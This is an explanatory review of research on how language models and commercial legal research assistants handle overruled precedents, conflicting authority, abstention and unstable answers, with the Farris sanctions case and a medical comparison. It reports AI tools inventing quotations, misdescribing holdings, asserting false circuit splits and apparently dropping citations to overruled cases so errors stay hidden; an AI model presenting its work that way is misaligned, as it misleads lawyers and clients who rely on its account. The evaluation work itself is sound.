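The researchers took 236 overrulings from the Constitution Annotated, an official guide to the US Constitution, which lists a decision as overruled only if a majority of the Supreme Court explicitly said it was overruling that decision. An earlier edition, GPO's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), warned that readers must sometimes deduce an overruling from related cases and that opinions on these may differ. The stricter rule makes the answer key more reliable but also makes the test easier than much real legal research.

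Each prompt contained the full text of the overruling decision, including any dissents. The median decision ran to 17,607 words and the longest to 116,455. *Hohn v. United States* (1998), which overruled *House v. Mayo* (1945), illustrates the three tasks:

- **Naming.** Which case or cases did *Hohn* overrule? An answer counted only if it named all of them. GPT-4o did the marking, and it agreed with human experts on 98% of a sample.
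- **Confirming.** Did *Hohn* overrule *House*? The model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the right answer was always "true".
- **Rejecting the reversed claim.** Did *House* overrule *Hohn*? The right answer was always "false", because a court can't overrule a decision that doesn't exist yet.

| Model | Named the overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
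|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

The five-case gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on naming could easily be due to chance, but their gap on confirming is unlikely to be.

The paper illustrates three types of naming error. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) allowed juries in death-penalty cases to hear about a murder's effect on the victim's family. It overruled both *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) and *South Carolina v. Gathers* (1989), but one response named only *Gathers*. Marking that response wrong seems fair, because a lawyer who relied on it might keep citing *Booth*.

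The other two errors involve *Garland v. Washington* (1914), which overruled *Crain v. United States* (1896). One response named *Rogers v. Peck* (1905), which appears in the opinion but wasn't overruled. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham* (1925), which was decided eleven years after *Garland* and appears nowhere in the opinion. The paper doesn't count how often each type of error occurred.

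### Abstentions and wrong denials

On the confirming task, where the correct answer was "true", GPT-5 answered "true" 178 times, "false" 55 times and "unknown" 3 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "true" 100 times, "false" 5 times and "unknown" 131 times. Excluding the "unknown" answers, Gemini was right 95% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5.

GPT-5 scored higher than Gemini, but it made 50 more wrong denials and 128 fewer abstentions. A wrong answer of "false" may lead a lawyer to cite a precedent that no longer holds, while "unknown" means the lawyer has to look the case up. Gemini is therefore the safer choice if a wrong denial is more than about two and a half times as bad as an unnecessary check, as it surely is in most legal work.

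Zhang and colleagues see the many "unknown" answers as a sign that the models were assessing their own uncertainty, with too high a threshold for committing to an answer. But Gemini often answered "unknown" about overrulings it could identify. It named the overruled case correctly for 173 opinions when asked an open question, but confirmed the overruling for only 100 when asked directly. So for at least 73 opinions, it could name the case but did not confirm the overruling. It gave only five wrong denials, so at least 68 of those answers must have been "unknown". The wording of the question, or the offer of "unknown" as an option, apparently made a large difference.

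The confirming task also can't show how often a model wrongly says that a precedent was overruled. A model that always answered "true" would score 100%, because "true" is the correct answer to every question. A fuller test would include decisions that the Court criticised or distinguished (found inapplicable to the facts before it) but left standing.

### Is it shallow reasoning?

The paper concludes that the models rely on "shallow logical heuristics rather than deep legal comprehension". Its main evidence is that, in the last two tasks, models that often failed to confirm a real overruling nearly always rejected a reversed one.

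The reversed task can be solved from the dates alone, as the researchers point out. A lawyer would reject the claim that a 1945 case overruled a 1998 one without reading either case. The task is a reasonable check on whether models understand chronology, which was its original purpose, but it doesn't test much of how they reason when the dates don't settle the answer. A model biased towards "false" would also do well on it, and GPT-5 gave that answer fairly readily, as its 55 wrong denials show.

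The researchers also argue that models lose track of chronology in complex tasks. Their only example, *Miles v. Graham*, comes from a model that named the right case for just two of the 236 opinions, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

The very low scores need another explanation. The researchers chose Qwen3 partly because it was among the top three models on LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents. It would be surprising if poor comprehension of overruling caused such a model to fail on 98% of opinions that state the answer. Trouble with long prompts or with the fixed data format required for answers could also make a model fail, regardless of its legal knowledge. The paper doesn't separate these possible causes.

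Some prompts may have been too long. At a typical 1.3 tokens per English word, the longest opinion is about 150,000 tokens, more than the 128,000 the paper lists as GPT-5's limit. But the median opinion would be only about 23,000 tokens, well within every model's limit, so cut-off prompts can't explain most of the failures. A model can still miss a passage in a prompt that fits.

A related test supports the idea that something other than legal understanding lowered the scores. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) asked models to classify how a later decision had treated an earlier one in each of 239 real citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 21 of the 30 cases in which the later decision either overruled or otherwise invalidated the earlier one or recognised that another court had done so. In the 236-case study, a preview version of the same model confirmed only 15 overrulings.

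The two tasks differ in that Demir and Canbaz supplied the categories and used court opinions that averaged only about 7,300 tokens. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the models saw full opinions or just the relevant paragraphs. Still, the model plainly had some ability to recognize overruling.

Its overall accuracy of 79% is less impressive, because a model that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have been right about 65% of the time. Demir and Canbaz therefore also scored each error by its severity, penalizing a model much more for mistaking an invalidated case for a neutral citation than for confusing two kinds of criticism.

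### Older opinions

Models did worse at naming the overruled case when the overruling decision was older:

| Date of overruling decision | Number of pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 64.7% | 35.3% | 17.6% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 72.3% | 53.8% | 24.6% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 74.7% | 82.5% | 39.0% |

GPT-5's decline is too large to be chance, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's could be, since one or two more correct answers in the earliest group would erase it. The evidence that every model is sensitive to a case's age, as the paper claims, is therefore clear for GPT-5 but weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other top model.

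Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language, different citation conventions and mostly modern training data. Another possibility is that GPT-5 answered partly from memory. Textbooks and news articles discuss recent overrulings such as *Dobbs* at length, so a model may know the answer before it reads the opinion. The researchers could have checked this by asking the same questions without the opinions, but they reported no such test.

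### Everyday claims about the law

Most people who ask about a precedent don't have the opinion in front of them and may not know which case it comes from. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,294 short claims about what US law allows, written in plain language without case names. A model has to label each claim as supported, refuted or overruled, and cite the Supreme Court cases that justify the label. A claim counts as overruled if it was true under a decision that a later one overturned.

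The team found these claims by looking for contradictions between cases:

1. A language model wrote claims from expert summaries of 3,299 Supreme Court cases, and a second model removed those that were unsupported or redundant. This left 7,583.
2. Checking every pair of claims from different cases would have taken more than 25 million comparisons. The team compared embeddings instead and kept 199,203 pairs that were similar enough to concern the same legal principle.
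3. The second model read these pairs and found 1,946 contradictions.
4. It then received the dates of both rulings and decided whether one had overruled the other. Its instructions were to treat the cases as consistent where possible.
5. If it found an overruling, the team checked the outcome recorded for the later case. An outcome such as "reversed" or "remanded" confirmed the label.

The last step is a weak check because "reversed" means the Supreme Court overturned the lower court's judgment in the case before it, which it often does without overruling any precedent. It can also overrule a precedent while upholding the lower court's judgment, as it did in *Payne*. The filter could therefore let through false overrulings and remove real ones.

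Human reviewers found the "overruled" label less reliable than the others, accepting 44 of 59 overruled claims (about 74%), compared with roughly 90% of supported and refuted ones. The test set contains only claims that passed this review, and an attorney who read 50 of them found no factual problems. But the 457 overruled claims in the training set had no such review, so a model trained on them would probably learn some false overrulings.

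The paper doesn't report separately how well models did on overruled claims. The only language model tested on the full task was GPT-4o, which correctly labeled 68.4% of the 500 test claims without web search. Answering "supported" every time would have scored 56%. Only 43 of the test claims are overruled, so a model could get them all wrong and still score 91%.

With web search, GPT-4o got 14 fewer claims right, which lowered its accuracy to 65.6%. That drop could be due to chance. Its score for citing the right cases also fell, from 0.309 to 0.281. Putta and colleagues blame noisy search results, including cases outside the 3,299 they had listed as valid. The benchmark gives no credit for a case outside the list, even a relevant one, so some of the loss may come from the scoring. Still, the result shows that web access doesn't guarantee better legal answers.

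### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the 236-case test on current models, and GPT-4o was already old when *CaseFacts* tested it. The closest newer evidence comes from Swidey, of the company Third Wave Systems, who gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok-3 the same legal questions and checked the cases they cited. Of 441 citations to cases that a public database confirmed as real, 30 (6.8%) were to decisions that later courts had overruled, vacated or otherwise treated negatively. The rate ranged from 5.8% to 7.9% across the four models and was 6.1% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7.

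For three of the four models, this was higher than the rate of invented cases. Outdated citations are also harder to catch, because looking up the case confirms that it exists. Checking whether the case supports the argument may not help either. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it, but not whether later courts overruled the case. The 6.8% figure includes more than overruled cases, because "negatively treated" also covers milder treatment.

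Swidey's checking method used models from two different developers to read later opinions that cited a case and look for signs that it no longer held. The results are encouraging. In a trial on 64 Supreme Court cases known to have been overruled, the first stage alone caught 96.9%. That is far above the 2025 scores for confirming an overruling, though Swidey's system can use several later opinions, while the models in the 236-case test had only one.

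### When the right authority is missing

Another recent test, *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026), measures whether models abstain when they should. It required 21 models to supply case citations from memory. None scored above 7 out of 100 at finding or completing the citations in real judicial opinions. When their answers scored poorly, 20 of the 21 still named a specific case more than 94% of the time instead of abstaining.

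The strict scoring counted a real and relevant case as wrong if the original judge hadn't cited it. Telling the models to abstain when unsure made them invent fewer citations but didn't help them find the right ones.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested newer models on 5,314 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, along with five possible holdings (statements of what the earlier court decided) and the option "none of these". In 1,670 of the questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer.

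The study compared six ordinary language models with four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These are five of the ten:

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
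| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong choices but rejected the right holding in a quarter of the cases where it was available. Gemini 3.8 Flash balanced these two kinds of error much better. Most of the ordinary models were small and cheap and ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so a leading model with more time to reason might do better.

Demir reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions by accepting Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed. Unnecessary referrals to a human rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. This trade is worthwhile as long as a wrong citation is at least slightly worse than an unnecessary referral.

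The test didn't include overruled cases, which Demir lists as another way authority can be missing. These may be harder to catch than swapped holdings, which don't fit the passage. An overruled holding can fit perfectly, since the passage need not mention that a later court rejected it.

### Too much trust in the newest law

A model can also make the opposite mistake and apply new law where the old law still governs. This happens mainly with statutes, since courts often judge an event by the version in force at the time. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested whether models could pick the right version from the facts of a case. The models scored over 70% when the newer law applied and below 25% when the older one did. Giving them simple hints about when each version applies substantially improved their scores.

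In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used 312 questions on German statutes to study two mistakes: applying repealed rules when the law changed after a model's training ended, and preferring newer rules when an older version governs. They also tested systems that extract the date of the events and then retrieve only the provisions in force at that time. They conclude that legal AI systems should treat the dates a provision was in force as a hard constraint, rather than leave the model to infer which version applies.

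For precedents, such a constraint requires a reliable record of which cases later courts have overruled. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows the danger of an incomplete record. It gave model graders a publisher's record of replaced documents and asked whether cited documents were still in force. With a correct record, the graders did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries, the graders caught markedly fewer of the affected citations than they had from the documents alone, usually without comment. Labelling the record as incomplete recovered most of the loss for three of the four graders but also brought back their false alarms.

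*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a research tool whose builders left out case-law search because the tool had no dependable way to tell whether a case was still good law. The tool instead searches past briefs and internal documents, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases. Commercial research services use citators to check this, and some now combine them with a language model.

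## Commercial legal research tools and the Farris brief

Most US lawyers look up cases on Thomson Reuters's Westlaw or LexisNexis's Lexis. Each service has a citator that records overrulings, called KeyCite on Westlaw and Shepard's on Lexis. In late 2023 both companies launched AI research assistants, which they promoted as a remedy for the invented cases that ChatGPT had produced. These assistants have access to the record of overrulings, which ordinary chatbots lack, so they should be better at telling which precedents still hold.

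### How an overruled case gets into an answer

The companies publish few technical details, but both assistants use retrieval. A search program picks a few documents from the company's database of cases, statutes and commentary, and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. The system also consults the citator at some point. In LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), a LexisNexis executive lists separate services that work out what the user wants, rank documents and validate citations through Shepard's.

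A legal research tool can pick up unsuitable authority at every step. Its database has to include overruled cases, partly because a case can be overruled on one point and still be good law on others. Search programs usually rank documents by how well their text matches the question, and an overruled opinion, or one from the wrong state, can match very well. The excerpt passed to the model may not mention the case's status, or the model may overlook it.

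The citator should catch the remaining errors, but it rates whole cases rather than the individual statements in an answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a trial run of Lexis+ AI. When asked about abortion restrictions, the tool gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which *Dobbs* had overruled. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a case that describes *Casey* but has not itself been overturned. *Reynolds* had a positive Shepard's symbol, which would have falsely reassured a lawyer who relied on it.

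Westlaw's assistant repeatedly stated rules from overruled or reversed cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the text first, then added citations and left out any case with a red KeyCite flag, which means that the case is no longer good law on at least one point. If so, omitting the citations removed evidence of the errors without correcting them. The researchers never saw the assistant cite a red-flagged case, but they couldn't inspect the system to confirm their explanation.

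Even invented cases can get into a legal research database. In 2023 a judge attached one to the opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent ruling on a lawyer who had filed a brief with fake citations. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis loaded the full text of the fake case and added links to its citations, then replaced the text with an image within days. Both services now put a warning on opinions that discuss fake citations.

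### The 2024 test

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale wrote 202 legal queries and publicly registered them before running the test, so they couldn't choose queries according to how the tools performed. In March and April 2024 they tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only practice guides and similar material. They added Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in May. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it a database to search. They told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess more.

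They scored every answer by hand, using these definitions:

- A *correct* answer is relevant and contains no false statement. It may be incomplete, but a single error makes it incorrect.
- A *grounded* answer backs its key statements with sources that support them and apply to the question. If a cited source doesn't support the statement or doesn't apply, the answer is *misgrounded*.
- A *hallucinated* answer is either incorrect or misgrounded.
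- An *accurate* answer is both correct and grounded. Refusals and correct answers without citations count as *incomplete*.

This definition of "hallucination" is unusually broad, since most people use the word for an invented case. It suits the problem of conflicting precedents because it also covers a faithful summary of a real case that is from the wrong jurisdiction or has been overruled.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the queries, Westlaw on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was that low only because more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. Westlaw gave fewer accurate answers (42%) than GPT-4 did (49%, by the paper's detailed counts) because a quarter of Westlaw's answers were incomplete.

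Seventy of the queries depended on the place or the date. The table shows how many answers to them were hallucinated.

| Type of query | Number | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit splits | 19 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Recent changes in a circuit's law | 11 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Questions the Supreme Court decided in 2000–2019 | 30 | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Local court rules | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
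| All 70 | 70 | 13 (19%) | 29 (41%) | 34 (49%) |
| The other 132 queries | 132 | 21 (16%) | 37 (28%) | 53 (40%) |

GPT-4, Westlaw and Lexis+ AI all did somewhat worse on these 70 queries than on the rest, though the difference for Lexis+ AI could easily be due to chance. Retrieval seems to have helped most with circuit splits and recent changes, where GPT-4 hallucinated on 21 of 30 queries, Westlaw on 12 and Lexis+ AI on 6. On the Supreme Court questions, GPT-4 did as well as Lexis+ AI and better than Westlaw, perhaps because its training text covered those decisions well.

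Each circuit-split query named a circuit. One was about what the prosecution must prove in the Sixth Circuit to convict someone of harbouring undocumented immigrants. The correct answer was the named circuit's rule, so the study measured whether a tool chose the right rule. It didn't measure whether the tool mentioned that other circuits disagree, which a lawyer might also want to know, for instance to argue that the circuit should change its position.

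Another 20 queries asked how one Supreme Court decision had treated an earlier one, such as by following or overruling it. Citators record this information, and the researchers took the pairs of cases from Shepard's data. The companies behind Lexis+ AI and Westlaw both own citators, but their assistants answered fewer than half of the queries accurately. Lexis+ AI answered eight of the 20 accurately and hallucinated on eight. Westlaw answered two accurately, hallucinated on five and left 13 incomplete.

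### Misread authority and imaginary splits

Some of the published errors concern whether a case is still good law or which courts can reverse others. One Lexis+ AI answer presented a rule on car searches from *Arturo D.*, a California case, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* One Westlaw answer stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska opinion didn't cite *Millbrook*.

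A tool can also report a conflict between sources that doesn't exist. According to a Lexis+ AI answer, the Eleventh Circuit hadn't settled what employees must prove when they claim an employer punished them for taking family or medical leave. The answer cited cases for two competing standards, but one of them was the most recent controlling decision, and the cases on the other side were older rulings from lower courts. A reader could mistake this answer for good disclosure.

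A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described a similar problem with the Westlaw and Lexis assistants. If asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, an assistant might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that doesn't support the answer. A made-up split may be harder to spot than an answer that picks one side of a real split without mentioning it, because an answer that admits disagreement seems careful.

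Magesh and colleagues also estimated that inapplicable authority, which covers overruled cases and those from the wrong court or jurisdiction, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 23% of Westlaw's. That is roughly 6% and 7.5% of all their answers, so the tools were much closer on this fault than their overall hallucination rates suggest. Westlaw's errors more often came from faulty reasoning about the documents it found, including several answers that stated the opposite of what a court had held.

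### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's research assistant. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the wrong product. The researchers replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the right one. The company then gave them access, and LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Westlaw's assistant hallucinated at nearly double the rate of Lexis+ AI. Some of that gap may come from answer length, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer.

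Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded to the retest for Thomson Reuters, writing that internal tests had shown about 90% accuracy on the questions customers actually ask. He argued that the study included types of question the company rarely or never sees, and that users can usually identify wrong answers quickly with the listed references and tools like KeyCite. LexisNexis told LawNext that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly, and that it had since released an improved version.

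Magesh and colleagues answer that they made the queries hard on purpose because hard questions most need research. They wanted to test the companies' claims to have solved hallucination, and never meant the rates as estimates for everyday use. Only the companies know what their customers ask. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, added that academics shouldn't have to be the only ones testing products on the market.

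The 90% and 42% figures for Westlaw don't necessarily contradict each other, since they come from different questions and the lower one counts incomplete answers as failures. Some of the queries were odd, such as one asking for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels, but removing all the false-premise and simple factual queries would raise Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to 37% and Lexis+ AI's from 17% to 19%. Lawyers in federal court also routinely deal with circuit splits. Dahn's point about KeyCite is weaker when an answer leaves out the overruled case, because the lawyer then has no citation to check.

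These rates are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal that August, both after the test. Some of the answer key is also out of date. The researchers marked Ask Practical Law AI wrong for saying that people in the Fifth Circuit who are under domestic-violence restraining orders can be barred from buying guns, because the circuit's appeals court had struck down a federal ban on such people having guns. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, about two months after the test.

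### Newer evaluations

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) ran the newest independent test of both companies' tools, reported in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in US states and used a survey by Department of Labor lawyers as the answer key. Westlaw's tool for comparing state laws was right 58% of the time and the Lexis+ AI equivalent 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%.

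Westlaw found 91% of the laws that existed but also reported 596 that, according to the key, did not exist. For example, it said that Alaska can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, and cited unrelated sections of the state's code. Lexis+ AI made few such errors but missed 71% of the laws on the list.

A specialised research system called STARA scored 83%, and 92% after the researchers corrected omissions in the government survey used as the answer key. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA, and the team corrected the key only where it affected STARA's score. The commercial tools might also have scored higher against a corrected key, though probably not high enough to match STARA. Westlaw's tool was also at a disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

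This test is only partly relevant to conflicting authority. State laws differ, but each question covered one state and had one answer, so the tools had to attribute each rule to the right state. The test did not require them to choose between two precedents or detect that a court had overruled one.

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* summarises an October 2025 report on legal research by the testing company Vals AI. Three specialised products, Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack, scored 78% to 81%, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and a comparison group of lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on surveys covering many jurisdictions, but the summary gives no separate result for overruled or conflicting cases. Vals AI didn't test the Westlaw or Lexis assistants for this report. An earlier Vals AI report tested CoCounsel on tasks such as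 summarising documents, but not on case-law research, and Lexis+ AI was withdrawn from it.

No published independent test seems to have measured how CoCounsel Legal or Protégé handles circuit splits and overruled precedents. For such a test, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes checking whether the authority cited for each important statement in an answer supports it in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date, and whether that authority still stands.

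### United States v. Farris

*United States v. Farris* (2026) describes in detail what went wrong with a brief that a lawyer prepared using CoCounsel. The case was decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug-trafficking case, and the trial judge had applied a sentencing rule that increases the punishment for people who led or supervised others. Farris appealed the increase. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with a 40-year career and no disciplinary record, filed the briefs.

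The judges first grew suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that didn't appear in the cited sources. One was attributed to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, and the other two to earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. The judges couldn't find similar wording in any relevant authority, so a mix-up of citations was unlikely.

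The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It said that the court in *Washington* had reversed an increase for a leadership role on similar facts, but the court had upheld the increase. The court did set aside an increase in *Anthony*, but only because of how the trial judge had counted the participants, which was irrelevant to Farris's appeal. The brief also said there was no evidence that the defendant in *Anthony* had supervised anyone, although the defendant had admitted to being a supervisor.

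In February 2026 the court ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority cited and explain how the briefs had been written and checked. Howe replied that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file, and followed the same process for the reply brief, which repeated two of the false quotations. Howe admitted not adequately reviewing or verifying the AI's draft. Reading *Washington* would have exposed the most serious error, because the decision went the other way.

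On April 3 the court ruled that Howe would not be paid for the appeal. It sent the opinion to its chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings, and to the trial court's chief judge and the Kentucky Bar Association. In a separate order it removed Howe from the case, had the clerk lock the briefs and appoint a new lawyer, and restarted the briefing schedule, which delayed Farris's appeal. Citing Magesh and colleagues, the judges warned that lawyers need to understand the risks of AI tools even if a trusted legal publisher sells them.

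None of the errors listed in the opinion concerned overruled or conflicting authority, and both precedents were real. A citator probably wouldn't have helped, because it can't detect that a brief misdescribes a case. The effect on a reader could still resemble a silent choice between conflicting precedents, because the brief presented a precedent against Farris as one in his favour.

The case also doesn't show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes. It is unclear from the opinion whether the drafting feature searched Westlaw's cases or worked mainly from the uploaded documents and the model's memory. Like Howe, at least one other lawyer or litigant has trusted a Westlaw product too much. Demir mentions that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

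The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases involving AI errors. It is apparently the public tracker that Demir reports as listing 2,203 matters by October 2026. Most entries concern invented cases, but in 933 of the matters someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support, as Howe did with *Washington*.

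## Unsettled questions that get a different answer each time

When judges or doctors disagree about the right answer, researchers can't check a model's answer against an agreed one, the way they can check its description of a precedent against the opinion itself. They can still test its consistency by asking the same question repeatedly. If the model recommends different sides on identical facts, its answers don't reflect a settled position, and the side a user sees depends partly on chance.

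### Five hundred split decisions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, ran this test on 500 disputes from the US federal appeals courts. Three judges usually hear each appeal, and the researchers chose only cases in which one of them dissented, so every case had two opposing judicial opinions. They excluded lawsuits based on state law, very long decisions, and very short ones, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points.

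OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments. Its instructions were to make the two sides equally strong and give no hint of who had won. It also changed the names of people and organisations, because the models being tested had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. Each question ended by asking which party should prevail.

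One question concerned a Colorado law that withheld the names of people facing traffic and alcohol charges from anyone who planned to send them advertising. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery programme, who had found clients by sending such advertising, argued that the law violated their right to free speech. The state wanted to protect the privacy of people who had not been convicted. The answer depended partly on whether the restriction went further than necessary, and reasonable judges can disagree about that.

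The researchers asked each of three models every question 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to 0. A model's *stability* on a question is the share of the 20 answers that matched its more common answer. A model that favoured one party 14 times and the other 6 times has a stability of 70%. The lowest possible value is 50%, and the researchers called a model unstable on any question where it scored below 100%.

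| Model | Unstable questions (of 500) | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

On the Colorado question, the three models were 55%, 60% and 50% stable. The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14 (28%), although its temperature is fixed at 1.

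Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why answers can vary even at temperature 0. A company's servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word.

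A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound legal analysis. The answers in each pair differed only in the weight given to each argument. A lawyer who asked once would therefore get a competent argument for one side, with no sign in the reasoning that a second attempt might favour the other.

The comparison with the courts is less informative. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that all three models' rates of agreement with the courts differ significantly from 50%, but they calculated their margin of error (about 1 percentage point) as if the 20 repeats of each question were separate questions. With 500 questions, the margin is closer to 4 points, so none of the models clearly did better or worse than chance.

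The models matched one another on 70% to 79% of answers, far more often than they matched the court. One explanation the researchers offer is that the summaries lean towards one side. If so, some questions were easier than the real disputes, and the models might be less stable on evenly balanced questions.

These questions are also slightly less open than they look, because a 2–1 ruling still binds courts in its circuit, and a lawyer there would need to know it. The 500 questions test how a model responds when given only the arguments, rather than whether it knows the ruling.

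### Four decisions on a hospital ward

Doctors face similar questions when guidelines don't fully cover a patient's case. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania wrote four short cases on which hospital doctors are known to differ. They gave each case to six models, five times per model, in a new session each time. They used the public websites at their default settings, as a doctor would, so some variation was to be expected.

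| Decision | Models' usual recommendations | Models that changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Transfuse a heart-failure patient whose haemoglobin is just below 7 | 4 transfuse, 2 wait | 4 of 6 |
| Restart a blood thinner soon after treatment for a bleeding ulcer | 3 restart, 3 wait | 4 of 6 |
| Discharge a pneumonia patient whose kidney test is slightly worse | 3 discharge, 3 wait | 2 of 6 |
| Give a temporary blood thinner while a patient pauses her usual one for a procedure | 1 yes, 5 no | 2 of 6 |

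The models disagreed with one another in every case. In 12 of the 24 combinations of model and case, the recommendation changed at least once across five runs, and in six of those the runs split three to two. Only OpenEvidence, the medical search tool, gave the same recommendation all five times in every case. It also wrote the most concise and authoritative answers, a style that Landon and colleagues warn can hide uncertainty. None of the six models explicitly pointed out that the cases had no clear answer.

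Five repeats will miss a lot of instability. If a model gives its less common answer 5% of the time, that answer has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in twenty repeats (1 − 0.95²⁰), but only a 23% chance in five. The Pennsylvania results therefore can't be compared directly with the legal ones, and a model with a perfect consistency score over three or five runs may still change its answer fairly often.

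### Stable answers on opposite sides

The pneumonia patient shows why even real stability isn't enough. He felt much better and wanted to go home, but his creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had risen overnight from 1.6 to 1.85. Suppose two doctors each ask a different model five times whether to discharge him:

- GPT-4o recommends discharge five times out of five, so its stability is 100%.
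- GPT-o1 recommends keeping him in hospital five times out of five, so its stability is also 100%.

These are the study's actual results. Each doctor could reasonably conclude that the matter was settled, but they would do opposite things. Gemini 2.0 Flash also recommended keeping him all five times, because it misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury in the same way each time.

The models here differed over clinical judgement rather than over two conflicting guidelines, but stability is calculated the same way when sources conflict. In the case of the dialysis patient, one panel would continue the SGLT2 inhibitor and another would stop it. A model that answers "continue" 20 times out of 20 and never mentions the other panel has a stability of 100%. Another model might name both panels every time but recommend continuing in 14 answers and stopping in 6. Its stability is only 70%,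 and nobody should rely on its recommendation, but the doctor can see from every answer that there is a conflict to look into. A test therefore has to score disclosure separately from stability.

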